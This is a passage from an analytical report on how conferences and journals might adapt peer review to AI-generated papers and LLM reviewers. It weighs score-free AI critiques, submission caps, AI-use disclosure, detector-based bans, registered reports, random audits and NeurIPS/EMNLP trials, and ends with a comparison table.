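Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, doubt that better reviewers can solve the problem. They list ten criteria from 13 sets of review guidelines and find that reviewers can judge only one, complete reporting, fairly reliably from the submitted paper. They argue that no reliable answer exists for novelty, significance, fit with the venue or clarity when the venue has to decide.

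They therefore want to limit how much an unexamined judgement can influence a decision. A reviewer who criticizes a paper shouldn't also turn that criticism into a score. A second evaluator should check important judgements, authors should be able to challenge them, and the record should show when a poorly supported judgement affected a decision.

One version of the proposal has two tracks. In the first, an AI system writes a critique without a score, and people record where they agree or disagree with it and what it missed before forming their own judgements. In the second, people write the critiques, and an AI system assigns each critique the rating that fits it best and checks whether the critique has enough support. An area chair or editor sees both. Authors can't raise the rating in the second track just by tailoring a paper to the AI system, because the rating depends on the human critique.

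The team tried this on one borderline paper with ChatGPT-5.1, four human supervisors and an area chair. All four supervisors said that checking the AI critique was easier than ordinary reviewing. But only two reportedly consulted the paper, so some of the work they saved may have come from not reading it. A supervisor who hasn't read the paper can't tell whether its wording misled the AI. The area chair didn't find the decision clearly harder or easier.

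A simpler way to keep authors' wording away from machines is to have the machines check reviews instead of papers. ICLR's earlier feedback trial did this, and so does a pilot described in ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*. REVAS flags reviews that may not follow the guidelines, and people decide whether each flag is justified. Authors gain little by writing for such a tool, but it can't detect whether a reviewer's opinion came from a chatbot.

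### Submission limits and public names

Some venues have started to limit how much authors submit. ICLR's 2027 author guidelines allow each person to appear on at most 20 papers, and on at most one paper that has no co-author qualified to review. A qualified reviewer is someone who has published at one of the listed AI venues. If authors exceed a limit, the organizers randomly desk-reject papers until everyone complies.

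In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, ICLR's program chairs report that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organizers desk-rejected a quarter of these papers. Those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee, though some were excellent. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers, and none had more than 20 accepted.

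Submission caps discourage authors from sending in many papers in the hope that one is accepted by luck. They do less to discourage authors from rewording papers to suit machine reviewers, and may even encourage it, because an author who can submit only one paper has more reason to perfect it. ICLR 2027 had caps and still reviewed more than twice as many papers as ICLR 2026, though the number might have been higher without them.

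The chairs acknowledge that the caps will hurt some good researchers, including junior authors with a backlog of papers and established scientists from other fields. They also worry that qualified reviewers will offer "gift authorships", adding their names to papers they didn't work on so that newcomers can submit more. Other venues face similar pressure. Hullman reports that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* now receives 500 submissions every 19 days, compared with about every 60 days in the past, and plans its own quotas. ACL Rolling Review introduced a policy on sustainable reviewing in October 2026, after submissions to a major language-processing conference grew rapidly.

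ICLR also publishes the authors' names for every submission after the decisions, including rejected and withdrawn papers. Reviewers don't see the names while judging. The program chairs stress that the policy isn't new, but they consider it more valuable now that AI can easily produce plausible papers. Public names should deter authors from submitting work that would embarrass them. A smoothly reworded paper isn't embarrassing, so the policy probably has little effect on authors who write for machine reviewers.

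### Disclosure and bans on AI rewriting

Journals and conferences can ask authors to disclose how they used AI. In its 2026 policy, ICLR threatened to desk-reject papers that used LLMs extensively without disclosing it, and its 2027 guidelines require every paper to include a statement on AI use. According to slides published by EIFL, a nonprofit that supports libraries, the Directory of Open Access Journals recommends that authors disclose any use beyond spelling and grammar checks, and that journals disclose their own tools, validate them and have people check the results.

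Rules requiring authors to disclose LLM use are easy to adopt, but they reveal only which tools an author used, not why. "We used an LLM to improve the writing" could describe one round of grammar corrections or 20 rounds of revision against a machine reviewer. A venue could ask whether authors had revised the paper in response to machine reviews, and how often. But it would have no good way to verify the answers, and reviewers could hold disclosure against honest authors.

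A venue could instead prohibit AI rewriting. The position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026, which publishes arguments about the direction of the field, required authors to write their papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the track's chairs ran Pangram's detector on about 970 submissions and desk-rejected 178 of them. For another 123, the chairs gave authors a chance to prove that they had complied.

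The detector divides a paper into passages and scores it by the share that it labels as AI-generated. With passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of papers scored at least 90%, compared with only 12.7% with passages of about 100 words. The chairs used the shorter passages to reduce the risk of false accusations, although this meant missing more AI text. They normally rejected papers without appeal only at scores of 90% or more, but they used lower thresholds if they had other evidence, such as an author's failure to declare any AI use.

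They also tested the detector on ten passages from papers that predate ChatGPT, and it flagged none of the permitted edits. This is reassuring, but ten passages is a very small sample. Applying a similar rule more widely would affect many more authors. With the detector's default settings, 43.7% of a sample of 996 papers from another NeurIPS 2026 track scored at least 50%.

People who write in a second language could easily be affected. The chairs classed translation and heavy line editing as borderline, and people who find English difficult often use LLMs for both. To appeal, authors needed a version history showing that they had worked out the substance before using AI. Someone who drafted in Korean in one program and translated the text in another may not have kept that history.

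A ban also fails to prevent some of the behaviour it targets. An author can get an LLM to review a draft, find out which claims it rates highly, and change the wording by hand. A detector would classify the result as human writing. Yet a colleague who had never thought about machine reviewers could have a paper rejected because of a translated paragraph.

### Reviewing plans and auditing results

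In results-blind review, reviewers judge a study's question and methods without seeing its findings. Some journals go further with registered reports, which they accept before the authors collect the data. If a journal had approved a plan for the sleep-app trial that listed total sleep and daytime tiredness among its outcomes, the authors would have had to report both. They would also have had less reason to exaggerate the nine-minute improvement, since the journal would already have accepted the paper.

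If journals reviewed study plans before there were results, authors could still write the plans to please a machine. Claims about novelty and importance might matter more, because reviewers would have no results to consider. This method suits trials and surveys, which researchers plan well in advance, but works poorly for much of machine learning, where authors can run an experiment in an afternoon and then write a "plan" for it. It also adds a round of reviewing, which overloaded conferences would resist.

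Audits move some of the checking to after acceptance. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* suggests that venues closely examine a random sample of accepted papers, for example by rerunning code or checking a theorem. Because a venue would examine only some papers this way, it could check each of them more thoroughly.

How well audits deter authors depends on the penalty for failing one. Suppose a venue audits 5% of accepted papers, and an author is considering a fragile result that would get the paper accepted but fail an audit. If failing is as bad for the author as losing 30 acceptances, the expected loss is 1.5 acceptances, which outweighs the one gained. If it is only as bad as losing two, the expected loss is 0.1. The paper recommends publishing audit findings as additions to the record instead of punishing authors. This is fairer to people who made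 honest mistakes, but it would deter cheats less.

Even a strict audit would do little about rewording if it only reran the code. Rewording doesn't change the results, so the paper would pass. Auditors would also have to compare the abstract with the evidence and publish a correction if the abstract overstated it.

### What NeurIPS and EMNLP are testing

NeurIPS is one of two conferences gathering better evidence on LLM-assisted reviewing. It ran a randomized experiment with an LLM built into its reviewing website, so the researchers could record each reviewer's exchanges with it and compare them with the final review. Some reviewers got more guidance than others, so the experiment can show whether guidance makes the LLM's help more useful. However, the participants volunteered, and they may be more careful or more enthusiastic about AI than other reviewers.

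The 2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) chose a safer design. Authors who opted in received AI reviews only after the rebuttal period, and the reviews played no part in decisions. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes a voluntary, anonymous survey about how useful and accurate the reviews were. Authors know their papers well enough to spot misreadings, but they may also prefer favorable reviews. As of early December 2026, neither study's page gave results.

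Neither experiment tests whether authors write differently when they expect a machine reviewer. A conference could test this by recruiting authors several months before the deadline. It would tell a random half that a machine will review their papers and the other half that only people will, and keep both promises. Researchers could then compare the submissions and have experts judge them without knowing which group each came from. If the papers differed mainly in emphasis, expecting a machine reviewer would be leading authors to reword their work. If more authors in the first group had corrected errors or added experiments, it would be improving the research.

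### Comparing the options

Where nobody has objected publicly, the last column names those who would probably bear the cost.

| Option | Behaviour it would change | Evidence so far | Main cost | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine reviews without scores or decisions | Authors have no official machine score to raise | Works at AAAI's scale; effect on authors unknown | Saves little human work | People who think machine reviews are better than human ones |
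| LLM use only with authors' consent | Authors can opt out of writing for a machine | ICML's policies had almost no effect on decisions; many reviewers broke the rules | Running two sets of rules | Reviewers who rely on LLMs |
| Testing before use | Rewording pays less if venues reject systems that fail | Reviewers in several experiments failed | A new test for every model | Organizers and developers in a hurry |
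| Publishing prompts after the deadline | Outsiders can audit the reviewer; authors can't tune papers to it that year | No trial | Authors know the old prompts the next year | Organizers who rely on secrecy |
| Checking claims | Authors put more effort into results that hold up | Theory and small tests; no full trial at a venue | Computing, and preparing code and data | Critics of checklists; small laboratories |
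| Separating criticism from scoring | A misled reviewer has less influence | A trial on one paper | Possibly more work for area chairs | Reviewers who would lose influence |
| Submission caps | Authors send fewer weak papers | ICLR 2027 still more than doubled in size | Turns away some good papers; gift authorship | Newcomers and prolific groups |
| Naming all authors after decisions | Authors avoid submitting embarrassing work | Long-standing practice at ICLR; effect on rewording unknown | Rejections become public | Junior authors |
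| Disclosure of AI use | Authors are more open about their tools | Hard to verify | Honest authors may face prejudice | Authors who fear that prejudice |
| Ban on AI rewriting | Authors write more of the text themselves | 178 desk rejections in one NeurIPS track | False accusations and appeals | Authors who write in a second language |
| Results-blind review | Authors have less reason to play up good results | Some journals use it; no test with machine reviewers | An extra round of review | Fields where experiments are quick |
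| Random audits | Authors avoid results that won't survive a check | Theory only | Expert time and computing | Authors whose data are hard to share |
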